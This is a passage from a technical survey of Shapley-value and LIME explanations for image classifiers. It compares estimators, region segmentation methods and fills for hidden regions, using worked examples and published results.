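Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than the older sampling method on two decision trees. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found roughly the reverse on three tabular datasets. To reach the same accuracy, plain KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs and permutation sampling needed 300 to 1,000. Pairing each set with its complement reduced KernelSHAP's runs to 250 to 1,000, and antithetical sampling reduced permutation sampling's to 200 to 500. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast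 Shapley Value Estimation*, showed that both methods are weighted sums of scores from random sets. Both estimate the same values but differ in how noisy they are on a given problem, so pairing may matter more than the choice of method.

Recent work has focused on which sets to draw. Each set contributes one row to KernelSHAP's regression, and *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a result by Musco and Witter on each row's leverage, a measure of its potential influence on the fit. Sampling by leverage gives every set size the same total probability. *PolySHAP* (2026), which adds interaction terms to the regression, recommends this scheme because it improves the estimates. However, *Adalina* (2026) proves that, for an unbiased version of KernelSHAP, the sufficient number of runs grows roughly as $M \log M$ under both this scheme and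 the ordinary one. With 60 regions and the accuracy target used for LIME's theorem, its formula for the ordinary scheme gives roughly 700,000 runs, which is still a lot but far fewer than LIME's theorem required.

Finely divided images need large numbers of runs. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that KernelSHAP took more than 100,000 runs to converge with 196 regions. Czarnecki and colleagues drew 50,000 samples for a photograph of a brown bear divided into 247 regions. On a supercomputer with A100 graphics processors, 1,000 samples took about an hour, but this included estimating the interactions between each pair of regions, which takes many more runs than Shapley values alone.

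### PartitionSHAP and the choice of groups

PartitionSHAP, a hierarchical estimator in the SHAP package, groups pixels to reduce the number of sets it has to evaluate. It cuts the image into two rectangles, cuts each of those in two, and continues towards single pixels, forming a tree of regions. It then divides the credit between the first two rectangles, divides each rectangle's share between its two parts, and so on. According to *ShapBPT* (2026), the estimator evaluates only sets that keep other branches of the tree whole. While it divides the credit within the left half of a photograph, for example, the right half is either all visible or all hidden.

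The resulting attributions are Owen values, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for players who belong to groups. (*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method* uses a different idea of Owen's, a formula for sampling ordinary Shapley values.) An Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of each group appear one after another. If the eyes and the nose form a group, the backdrop can come before or after both, but not between them. The user could instead group the backdrop with the eyes or with the nose, and the attributions depend on this choice.

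| Grouping | Eyes | Nose | Backdrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley values) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| eyes with nose | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.15 |
| nose with backdrop | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.075 |

All three rows come from the same eight scores, and each adds up to 0.80. But grouping the nose with the backdrop gives the eyes more credit than the nose, even though the two have identical effects in every situation. Symmetry now holds only within a group, so a rectangular cut that separates the eyes from the nose could create a difference that has nothing to do with the classifier.

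Grouping the regions greatly reduces the number of runs. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, consider 50 regions arranged as two groups, each with five subgroups of five regions. They put the number of runs at $2^{2+5+5}$, or 4,096. Counting every distinct set needed for all 50 attributions gives 9,724, still far fewer than the roughly $10^{15}$ needed without grouping.

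### Do the axioms suit images?

Zhou and colleagues argue that the hierarchy does more than save time, because two of Shapley's axioms suit images badly. They object to symmetry because a pixel's effect on a convolutional network depends on its position and neighbours, so two pixels almost never have the same effect in every situation. That may be true, but it would show only that the axiom rarely applies, not that it gives a wrong answer.

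The dummy axiom gives zero to a pixel that never changes the score, whichever other pixels are hidden. They object that a pixel may add nothing while its neighbours are visible, so every pixel in an important patch could look like a dummy and get zero. This doesn't follow, because if every pixel in the patch were a dummy, uncovering them one by one would never change the score, and the patch wouldn't matter either. When two regions are interchangeable, such as the two eyes in a face when the classifier needs only one, the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

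Zhou and colleagues replace the two axioms with group versions. Symmetry applies only to members of the same group, and every member of a group that never changes the score gets zero. They report that these axioms, together with efficiency and linearity, lead to the Owen value. The formula works with any groups, so the quality of the explanation depends on choosing sensible ones.

This part of their argument is stronger, as the table for the face illustrates. They propose that a hierarchy should have the "positive T-property", meaning that if the classifier recognises a dog in a small segment, it should also recognise one in the larger segment that contains it. Rectangular cuts can violate this by combining a dog's face with so much clutter that the classifier no longer recognises the dog. Their method, O-Shap, starts with segments bounded by detected edges. It runs the classifier on each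 segment alone, with the rest of the image replaced by a mean value, and merges neighbours that get similar scores.

The proof that O-Shap always satisfies the T-property assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores, which is not always true. For example, the forgery detector that compares the two halves of a face gives each half by itself a score of 0.9, so O-Shap would merge them, but the merged face would score 0.1.

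On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, O-Shap's heatmaps overlapped the objects better than plain SHAP's, scoring 0.34 against 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. Plain SHAP did better on a test that used bounding boxes, scoring 0.61 against 0.47. Both tests measure how well the heatmaps match the object's location, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

The timings do not show the advantage the theory predicts either. Zhou and colleagues describe SHAP's running time as exponential in the number of pixels, but it rose only from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds when the images got 64 times larger, so the program must have used an approximation. O-Shap was faster at every size they tested, but its time rose tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.19 seconds, so its lead shrank as the images grew.

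### Shortcuts through the network

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP need fewer runs of the network because they use its internals. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares the network's internal activity for the photograph with its activity for a reference input. DeepSHAP works backwards from the score, layer by layer, calculating how much of the change in each unit's output to assign to each of its inputs, relative to the change in that input. It multiplies these rates together until it reaches the pixels.

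Lundberg and Lee present this as an approximation that assumes independent inputs and a network that is close to linear. Even when each step is exact, the combination may not be. Suppose that a network's output is

$$\max(0,\; 2e + n - 1),$$

where $e$ and $n$ are 1 if the eyes and the nose are visible and 0 if they are hidden. The output is 0 with nothing visible, 1 with the eyes, 0 with the nose and 2 with both, so the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. DeepSHAP first finds that the sum inside the brackets rises by 3, of which the eyes supply 2 and the nose 1. The output rises by 2, so it multiplies both by 2/3 and gets 1.33 and 0.67. The total is right but the division is not, because the rule ignores the fact that the nose has no effect by itself. Controlled tests have also found attributions of mixed sign in DeepSHAP's heatmaps.

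GradientSHAP is a variation on integrated gradients. It draws many random images from the background distribution instead of starting from one fill, and measures the score's sensitivity at one random point on the straight line from each image to the photograph. This approximates SHAP values if the inputs are independent and the classifier is roughly linear along those lines. In the small network above, with zeros as the background, it would converge on the same 1.33 and 0.67 as DeepSHAP.

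Jethani and colleagues needed 5 to 6 minutes to explain 1,000 images with DeepSHAP, compared with 454 to 1,090 minutes with KernelSHAP. On a ResNet50 network, Zhou and colleagues measured 1.82 seconds per image for GradientSHAP and 3.65 seconds for their SHAP baseline, but GradientSHAP's heatmaps overlapped the objects less, with a score of 0.17 against 0.28.

### Networks that predict the attributions

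KernelSHAP starts from nothing for every photograph. FastSHAP, from Jethani and colleagues, instead trains a second network, the explainer, to look at an image and output its Shapley values directly. Training doesn't require any correct Shapley values, which would be too expensive to compute. The program picks a random image and class, draws a set $S$ with KernelSHAP's weights, and adjusts the explainer to reduce

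$$\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big)^2,$$

the squared difference between the actual change in the score and the change that the explainer's attributions predict. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the explainer that minimises this error while satisfying efficiency outputs exact Shapley values.

An optional correction enforces efficiency by dividing any shortfall equally among the attributions. If an explainer gave the face attributions of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.06, the total would be 0.12 too low, and the correction would add 0.04 to each. Jethani and colleagues skipped this step in their image experiments, so those attributions need not add up to the change in the score.

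One way to get $v(S)$ is to train a second network to reproduce the classifier's probabilities from partly hidden images. This avoids the need to choose a fill colour, but the attributions then describe the second network, which may not respond to a partly hidden image as the original classifier would.

Once trained, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds. Training took 146 minutes for Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and 694 minutes for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Including training, FastSHAP would take less total time than KernelSHAP after about 134 images on Imagenette and 1,530 on CIFAR-10. It would take less total time than DeepSHAP on Imagenette after about 24,500 images.

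Accuracy is harder to establish. Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with near-exact Shapley values on tabular data, but this was not feasible for images with 196 regions. They instead removed regions from the most to the least important and measured how quickly the predicted label changed. On Imagenette, FastSHAP had an average accuracy of 0.51 on this test, where lower is better, against 0.68 for KernelSHAP with a black fill and 0.61 for KernelSHAP with the stand-in network. Part of FastSHAP's lead over KernelSHAP with a black fill therefore came from how the regions were hidden. When they added the most important regions first, where higher is better, KernelSHAP with the stand-in network scored 0.82 and FastSHAP 0.79.

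ViT Shapley, from Covert and colleagues, applies the same idea to vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, in this case 196. Such a network can ignore a hidden patch altogether, so the patch needs no fill. Covert and colleagues first fine-tuned the classifier on images with random patches missing, because its predictions otherwise became unreliable when many were hidden. They also proved a limit on the explainer's average error,

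$$\text{average error} \le \sqrt{2H_{M-1}\,(L - L^*)},$$

where $L$ is the explainer's training loss, $L^*$ is the loss that exact Shapley values would have, and $H_{M-1} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M-1}$. With 196 patches, a loss 0.01 above the minimum guarantees an average error of no more than about 0.34 over the whole list of attributions. Nobody knows $L^*$ in practice, so the result is more useful for comparing two explainers than for certifying one.

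ViT Shapley was estimated to be as accurate as KernelSHAP with about 120,000 model runs. It also did best in a test that deleted the most important patches first. On X-rays with abnormalities, the probability of the correct class averaged 0.31, compared with 0.54 for the next-best method and 0.85 for random deletion. Its advantage was especially clear for classes other than the correct one, where most competing methods produced much the same heatmap for every class.

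Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025) introduced FW-Shapley, which can emphasise small or large visible sets, whereas ordinary Shapley values give every set size the same total weight. The resulting values satisfy symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom, but not necessarily efficiency. FW-Shapley took 1.42 seconds per 1,000 images, the same as FastSHAP, and scored 27% higher on average in a test that added the most important pixels first. Panda and colleagues didn't report the corresponding test of removing pixels, although Jethani and colleagues had argued that an accurate explanation should do well on both. The derivation also assumes that neighbouring set sizes have nearly equal weights, which is untrue of the very smallest or largest sets when the emphasis is strong.

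By late 2026, learned estimators were being applied to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate how strongly each word and image region pulls an answer towards what the model would say from the text alone. FastSHAP's training would need a full run of a large model for every new set, so their Seq2SHAP stores a batch of scores in advance and learns from rough KernelSHAP estimates. Zhang and colleagues had used a similar approach for image classifiers, relying on the errors in the estimates to average out over training.

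Seq2SHAP took 0.13 seconds per answer, while KernelSHAP with 1,500 samples took 23.37. The two methods' summary scores, one per answer, had a correlation of about 0.99, but this is only weak evidence that they agree on individual regions. KernelSHAP with 200 samples took 3.3 seconds and agreed with the 1,500-sample version slightly better than Seq2SHAP did. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues checked symmetry and the dummy axiom only approximately and did not test linearity.

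### Choosing an estimator

The choice mostly depends on the number of regions, access to the network and the number of images to explain.

| Situation | Estimator | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a dozen regions or fewer | every set | 4,096 runs for 12 regions | regions too coarse |
| Scores only, dozens of regions | permutation sampling or KernelSHAP, with pairing | hundreds to many thousands of runs per image | sampling error |
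| Scores only, fine detail, limited runs | PartitionSHAP | set by the user | groups that cut across objects |
| Access to gradients or layers | GradientSHAP or DeepSHAP | seconds or less per image | strong interactions between regions |
| Thousands of images, one fixed classifier | FastSHAP or ViT Shapley | hours of training, then milliseconds per image | errors on unfamiliar images |

Someone auditing a commercial face matcher usually gets only a score, which rules out DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. To find out whether the matcher relies on the eyes, the mouth or the background, ten regions are probably enough, and the auditor can run all 1,024 sets of regions to avoid sampling error. For a finer heatmap, the auditor could keep doubling the number of samples until the attributions no longer change enough to affect the conclusion.

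A learned estimator makes more sense for a developer who explains every decision of a system in use. The estimator must be retrained whenever the classifier changes, and a low average error doesn't guarantee a good explanation of a particular face. A useful check is to run KernelSHAP with a large number of model evaluations on a few dozen images, including unusual ones, and compare its attributions with the estimator's region by region.

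## Dividing the image into regions

Every estimator described so far takes the regions as fixed, but changing them changes the attributions, even if the classifier, the photograph and the fill stay the same. Suppose the user had treated the nose and backdrop of the three-region face as one region. Only four of the eight scores would remain: 0.10 with everything hidden, 0.20 with only the eyes visible, 0.20 with only the nose and backdrop visible, and 0.90 with everything visible. The eyes and the combined region would then get Shapley values of 0.40 each, and the result would not show that the nose matters more than the backdrop. Merging the eyes and the nose instead raises the backdrop's value from 0.10 to 0.15, as grouping them did.

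All of these numbers are correct. The backdrop's average effect is 0.10 when the eyes and the nose can disappear separately, and 0.15 when they can only disappear together. Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that the choice of units defines the question that the explanation answers.

### How the common methods work

Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, doesn't let the user set the number of regions directly. The number depends on the image and, indirectly, on the algorithm's settings. *Superpixels* (2016), a benchmark of segmentation algorithms, found that quickshift produced more regions when an image had speckled noise and fewer when it was blurry. A grainy photograph and a sharp one of the same face can therefore get explanations with different numbers of regions.

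SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) starts from a target number of regions, $k$. For an image of $N$ pixels, it places $k$ centres on an even grid with a spacing of $S = \sqrt{N/k}$, then assigns each pixel to the nearest centre in its neighbourhood. The distance combines colour and position,

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance across the image, and $m$ is a setting called compactness. SLIC then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats the process until the centres settle. A high $m$ gives compact, nearly square regions, while a low $m$ lets them follow edges in colour. On a 224-by-224 image with $k = 49$, the centres start 32 pixels apart, so a much smaller detail will often share a region with its surroundings. The count usually stays near the target, although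 *A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation* (2024) found it moderately sensitive to noise and blur.

The comparisons below also include two older algorithms. Felzenszwalb's algorithm joins neighbouring pixels when the difference across their boundary is small compared with the variation on either side, which produces regions of very uneven size. Watershed treats strong edges as ridges in a landscape and floods that landscape from chosen starting points, so each basin becomes a region. A compact version also uses distance from the starting point, which keeps the regions more even.

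A regular grid divides every image into the same number of equal rectangles, whatever the image shows. This makes images easy to compare, but one rectangle may contain half an eye and a piece of wall. Zhou and colleagues criticise both grids and SLIC for splitting objects or merging unrelated ones.

Segment Anything is a network trained to outline objects in any picture. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, use it to make regions for LIME. They prompt it with a grid of 32 by 32 points, discard outlines that cover fewer than 500 pixels, and arrange the rest in a tree, where a car, for example, is placed above its doors and windscreen. LIME normally uses only the top level of the tree, and any leftover pixels join the nearest region. The user can then split the most important objects into their parts and run LIME again. *Re-purposing SAM into Efficient Visual Projectors for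 MLLM-Based Referring Image Segmentation* (2025) notes that Segment Anything, unlike SLIC, adapts the number of regions to the scene.

People can also draw the regions themselves. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user outline an object or upload an outline, then divides the inside and the outside separately by clustering. The user chooses how many regions each part gets, so a skin lesion can be divided more finely than the skin around it.

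### What changes with the number and size of regions

For a fixed number of copies, more regions usually mean noisier attributions. In one test on 50 images, Knab and colleagues repeated each explanation eight times with a stabilised version of LIME and counted the regions whose attribution changed sign. An average of 2.6 regions changed sign with Segment Anything and 31.3 with quickshift, which produced many more regions.

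Splitting a region also divides its attribution among the pieces. LIME's coefficients can shrink sharply, as they did for the shape detector, while Shapley values still add up to the same total across the image. With either method, an important object can drop out of a list of the top five regions. If a hat with an attribution of 0.40 is split into eight pieces with 0.05 each, a collar with 0.06 will outrank all of them.

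Coarse regions can hide the reason for a prediction. Knab and colleagues used LIME to explain why a classifier's top label for a photograph of a horse-zebra cross was "zebra". LIME highlighted the entire animal when the regions were whole objects and the zebra-like markings when they were parts, which is a more useful answer. But across their 100 test images, removing the highlighted regions changed the prediction 72 times with whole objects and only 45 times with parts. The coefficients also varied more over repeated runs with parts, with a standard deviation of 0.014 compared with 0.010 for whole objects.

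Hiding a larger region removes more of the image, so a large region can outrank a small one partly because of its size. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that hiding random superpixels disturbed a vision transformer more than hiding random 16-by-16 patches, probably because the superpixels were larger on average. Very small regions are often nearly uniform, because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, and Sokol and Flach note that filling such a region with its mean colour hides very little.

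### Comparisons on natural images

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, asked whether the regions matter more than the formula that turns scores into attributions. They explained three ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs, dividing each photograph with either a 7-by-7 grid or SLIC with a target of 49 regions. They measured explanation quality as the average score when the least important pixels are removed first, minus the average when the most important are removed first, so higher is better. Switching from the grid to SLIC raised the result from 15.0% to 17.4% for LIME and from 14.6% to 17.5% for SHAP. LIME and SHAP differed by less than half a percentage point with either set of regions.

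The grid's hard edges explain some of its disadvantage. Blending the attributions of nearby regions at each pixel raised SHAP's result on the grid to 16.7%, although it also raised the result with SLIC to 18.3%.

The formula mattered a great deal when there were few copies. With 50 random copies, LIME and SHAP both scored 6.8%, while RISE, which just averages the scores of the copies in which a region is visible, scored 16.0%. A regression that has to estimate about 50 coefficients from 50 copies can match the copies' scores almost perfectly and still get the coefficients badly wrong. With 400 copies, the formulas all scored between 22.3% and 24.1%. Using 4,000 or 8,000 copies, depending on the network, raised each formula's score by less than three points.

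Knab and colleagues adjusted five segmentation methods to produce similar numbers of regions, about 21 per image, and used each with LIME on the same 100 images. Segment Anything's lead was largest when the highlighted regions were removed: the prediction changed 72 times, compared with 44 for watershed, 43 for Felzenszwalb, 39 for SLIC and 33 for quickshift. Its highlighted areas were somewhat larger, which makes a change more likely. When only the highlighted regions remained, the prediction stayed the same 79 times with watershed and 77 times with Segment Anything. With standard LIME, SLIC and watershed also did better than Segment Anything when regions were removed one at a time.

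The 87 people in the user study preferred the Segment Anything explanations, rating them 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the next best. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, since people like to see whole objects. Segment Anything can also fail completely. On a photograph of a hermit crab against sand, it returned the whole image as one region, so LIME had no separate regions to compare.

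*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses nested shapes as regions. It applies a series of brightness thresholds, takes each connected light or dark area, fills its holes, and labels it by size and geometry, such as "small circle". On ImageNet, KernelSHAP with these shapes scored 0.876 on a test that restores the most important pixels first, against 0.736 with 50 SLIC regions. Pixels outside every shape stay visible in every altered copy of the image, so the method can't assign them any importance. A small shape also stays visible whenever a larger one around it does, so hiding a pupil has no effect while the whole eye is visible. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect the method to work less well when a classifier relies on fine texture.

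### Telnoff and colleagues on scanned documents

Superpixels work poorly on documents because the meaning of a page depends more on its text and layout than on areas of similar colour. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. They then used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which the network often confuses. They filled hidden regions with black, applied no ridge penalty, and varied the number of altered copies of each page from 100 to 8,000.

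The study compared quickshift and SLIC with regular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the text. Some versions combined the boxes with a grid over the rest of the page. Consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means the regions always come in the same order. The insertion test restores the most important regions first, and the deletion test removes them first. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

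| Regions | Consistency | R-squared | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
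| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the high consistency of the text boxes partly to their match with the page's structure, but the number of regions may matter more. The 4-by-4 grid was the most consistent even though it does not depend on what is on the page, and consistency fell steadily as the grid around the text boxes became finer. When Knab and colleagues matched the number of regions across all five methods, the coefficients varied about equally, with standard deviations between 0.010 and 0.012.

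The most consistent regions did not give the most faithful explanations. Text boxes beat the 4 × 4 grid on both insertion and deletion, probably because a large grid cell combines useful text with its surroundings. R-squared was also a poor guide to faithfulness. It was highest when the page was divided into text boxes plus one region for everything else, but that division had the worst deletion score and the second-worst insertion score. R-squared also rose slightly as the grid went from 10 × 10 to 30 × 10, perhaps because a surrogate with more coefficients can fit more of the noise.

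Quickshift had the second-best deletion score and the worst insertion score. This may be because the network's score collapses as soon as black patches cover part of the page, whichever regions are covered first. Deleting the regions in random order would test this. The text boxes may also have an unfair advantage, because they don't cover the whole page and the margins and ruled lines may have stayed visible throughout. Adding a single region for everything outside the boxes cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179.

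The choice of regions also affected whether LIME exposed a shortcut. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code that reveals their category, and earlier researchers had found that networks rely on these codes and lose accuracy when the codes are covered. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand and found that LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them when the regions were text boxes. When SLIC defined the regions, the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and its rank on one page was 71st. An analyst who looked only at the top SLIC regions would probably have missed the shortcut on those 10 pages.

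They blame the coarseness of SLIC's regions, but a rank of 71 means the page had at least 71 regions. The more specific problem is that SLIC didn't give the code its own region. The comparison also somewhat favors text boxes, since it starts from the 15 pages on which they found the code. Covering the code on each page and rerunning the network would show how often the network depended on it.

### Earlier work on medical images

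Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells the network classified correctly, they measured the overlap between LIME's top region and an area a person had marked as relevant, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.52 when default quickshift divided the image into regions, 0.86 with Felzenszwalb, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with compact watershed.

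Quickshift reached 0.89 after tuning, so most of its deficit came from its default settings. Schallner and colleagues tuned all the methods to maximise this overlap, which makes the tuned results look better than they might on new images. Methods also score higher when they agree with a person, so the test mostly measures plausibility.

Hryniewska and colleagues developed LIMEcraft after finding that LIME worked poorly on medical images without sharp boundaries. In one example, automatic segmentation divided a skin lesion into only two regions but the surrounding skin into much smaller ones. In a test on ten images of handwritten digits, explanations changed less under strong noise when the user had outlined the digit. This is partly built into the method, because noise can't move an outline the user has fixed.

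LIMEcraft also lets users edit a region instead of hiding it. Recolouring one lesion changed the network's prediction from a harmless mole (55%) to a benign keratosis (almost 100%). Hiding regions could not have revealed this effect of colour, however the image was divided, because hiding a region removes its colour and shape together.

In a survey of 20 people, LIMEcraft got better ratings than LIME on every question, but Hryniewska and colleagues warn that users won't outline something they don't expect to matter. On a scanned invoice, for example, a user would probably outline the table and the letterhead but leave the identification code in the background.

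### Choosing and reporting the regions

The best regions depend on what the user wants to know. Two regions are enough to find out whether a face classifier relies on the background, and four runs of the classifier give an exact answer. To find out which facial features matter, the user can place regions around landmarks such as the corners of the eyes. A detail the user suspects, such as a watermark or a hospital label, should have its own region.

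Searching for unknown shortcuts requires at least two sets of regions with different boundaries, and a closer look wherever their results disagree. *PAMI* (2023) averages the heatmaps from several segmentations, but this would dilute a small detail that only one of them isolates. Repeating the explanation with the same regions is not a substitute for comparing different ones. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten LIME runs with fixed regions agreed closely on the ranking of the top ten regions (0.889, where 1 is complete agreement), but they would have agreed just as closely if every run had merged the same important detail into the background.

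Researchers should report the algorithm and its settings, the size of the image when they divided it, the number of regions obtained, and whether any pixels belonged to no region. If they tuned the settings or drew the regions by hand, they should say how, and whether they had already seen the results. For SLIC, a sufficient description might be "50 regions requested, 44 to 52 obtained, compactness 10, images resized to 224 by 224", along with the software version and a picture of the outlines.

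## Choosing what replaces a hidden region

After dividing the image into regions, the user has to choose what replaces the hidden ones. A convolutional network cannot skip a hidden region, because it slides small filters across the whole picture and needs a value at every position. As Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, people who test such networks can only use replacement pixels they hope are meaningless.

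The choice of replacement can change how much credit each region gets. In the three-region face, the score was 0.60 with only the eyes and the nose visible, and 0.90 with the backdrop visible too. Suppose the hidden regions were filled with black, and that switching to a plain wall raises the 0.60 to 0.90 but leaves the other seven scores unchanged. The backdrop now adds nothing in any order, so its Shapley value falls from 0.10 to 0. The eyes and the nose add 0.10 each by themselves and 0.80 together, so they get 0.40 each. The backdrop's original 0.10 therefore came only from the classifier's reaction to the black fill. LIME with equal weights also gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0 with the new fill.

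### The fills and their value functions

In the formulas below, $f$ is the classifier's score, $S$ is the set of visible regions, $\bar{S}$ is the set of hidden regions, and $x_S$ is the visible part of the image $x$. The value function $v(S)$ is the score that goes into the table for $S$.

| Fill | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| One colour | $f(x_S, r_{\bar{S}})$, where $r$ is a plain image |
| Region mean | $f(x_S, r_{\bar{S}})$, where $r$ shows each region in its own mean colour |
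| Blur | $f(x_S, r_{\bar{S}})$, where $r$ is a blurred copy of $x$ |
| Pixels from other images (marginal) | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})]$, the average over background images $x'$ |
| Content that fits the visible part (conditional) | $\mathbb{E}[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S]$, the average over images that match $x$ in $S$ |
| Inpainting | $f(G(x_S))$, where the network $G$ generates the missing part |
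| Dropped tokens | $f(x_S)$, where the classifier runs on the visible patches alone |

The fill also affects the sum of the Shapley values, which equals the score of the intact image minus $v(\varnothing)$, the score with every region hidden. With a black fill, $v(\varnothing)$ is the score of a black picture. With a marginal fill, it is the classifier's average score on the background images. With region means, it is the score of a mosaic, which may still be high, as it was for the husky photograph.

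Black is popular because an input of zero seems neutral, but Jain and colleagues consider the choice arbitrary, partly because networks add constants of their own to their inputs. Many programs first subtract the average colour of the training images, which makes zero a mid-grey instead of black. The fill colour also affects methods other than LIME and SHAP. Jain and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee that heatmaps from integrated gradients can change significantly with it.

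Blurring avoids hard-edged patches but leaves some of the content in place. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) obscured or replaced the bird in 1,000 photographs in four ways. The Inception-v3 network classified 92.3% of the intact photographs correctly, compared with 26.4% when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was replaced with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. Random noise gave the lowest accuracy but is not necessarily the best fill, since it may also have disrupted the network's response to the rest of the picture.

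Marginal fills also require choosing whether to fill all the hidden regions from the same background image. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if both eyes are open and 0 otherwise, and that half the people in the background set have both eyes open and half have both closed. With everything hidden, the average score is 0.50 if the two eyes come from one photograph and 0.25 if they come from two separate ones. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the same arithmetic to show that these are different methods. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Shapley variants with different background distributions, including these two, on tabular data, and none did best on every measure.

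### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional fill. This fill is hard to compute, so KernelSHAP approximates it with the marginal fill, which gives the same result when the features are independent. Some researchers then argued that the marginal fill was better than the conditional fill, while others argued that it caused SHAP's errors.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the marginal fill with an example of two yes-or-no features, which carries over easily to images. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a person is wearing a badge and 0 otherwise, and ignores the background. Half of the photographs show employees with badges in an office, and the other half show visitors without badges outdoors. The table gives the scores for a photograph of an employee.

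| | Marginal fill | Conditional fill |
|---|---|---|
| Score, nothing visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score, badge area visible | 1 | 1 |
| Score, backdrop visible | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score, both visible | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the badge area | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of the backdrop | 0 | 0.25 |

The difference is in the third row, where only the office is visible. There, the conditional fill uses only photographs taken in the office, and everyone in those photographs wears a badge, so the backdrop gets half of the credit although the classifier never uses it.

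Janzing and colleagues trace the mistake to a confusion about causes. Offices and badges go together in the world, but the pixels of the badge area are an input to the program, and someone can change them without changing the backdrop. To find out what an input does, one should set it to a value and let the other inputs vary as they normally would, without adjusting them to match. The marginal fill does this. They wrote the paper partly to discourage others from trying to improve SHAP with better approximations of the conditional fill.

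Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from the axioms. The dummy axiom gives zero credit to a region that never changes the scores in the table. With a conditional fill, those scores depend on the data as well as the classifier, so a region that the classifier ignores can still receive credit, as happened with the office backdrop. In a model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten measurements, conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven as well.

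They also point out that conditional averages are hard to compute from real data. The obvious method is to average over the training examples that match the visible part exactly. But hardly any two photographs share an identical region, so as soon as one region is visible, the only match is the photograph itself. The first region revealed in each order would then get all the credit. In the three-region face, the eyes, the nose and the backdrop would each get about 0.27, regardless of how the classifier uses them. A usable conditional fill therefore needs a model of what could plausibly be in the gap, and that model will have its own errors.

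The first argument for the conditional fill is that replacing pixels without regard to the rest of the image can make the image unrealistic. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows handwritten digits with pixels pasted in from other digits. The results look like scattered fragments. A network trained on real digits may respond to them unpredictably, and the explanation averages these responses.

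In one of their tests, the right answer was known in advance. They generated 10,000 data points of 20 numbers each. In 99% of the points, all the numbers were close to the same value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five numbers were close to the opposite value from the rest. A standard outlier detector identified all of these outliers, so a correct explanation should give its five largest attributions to those first five numbers. With marginal fills, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test with minimal noise in the data, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional fills failed far less often.

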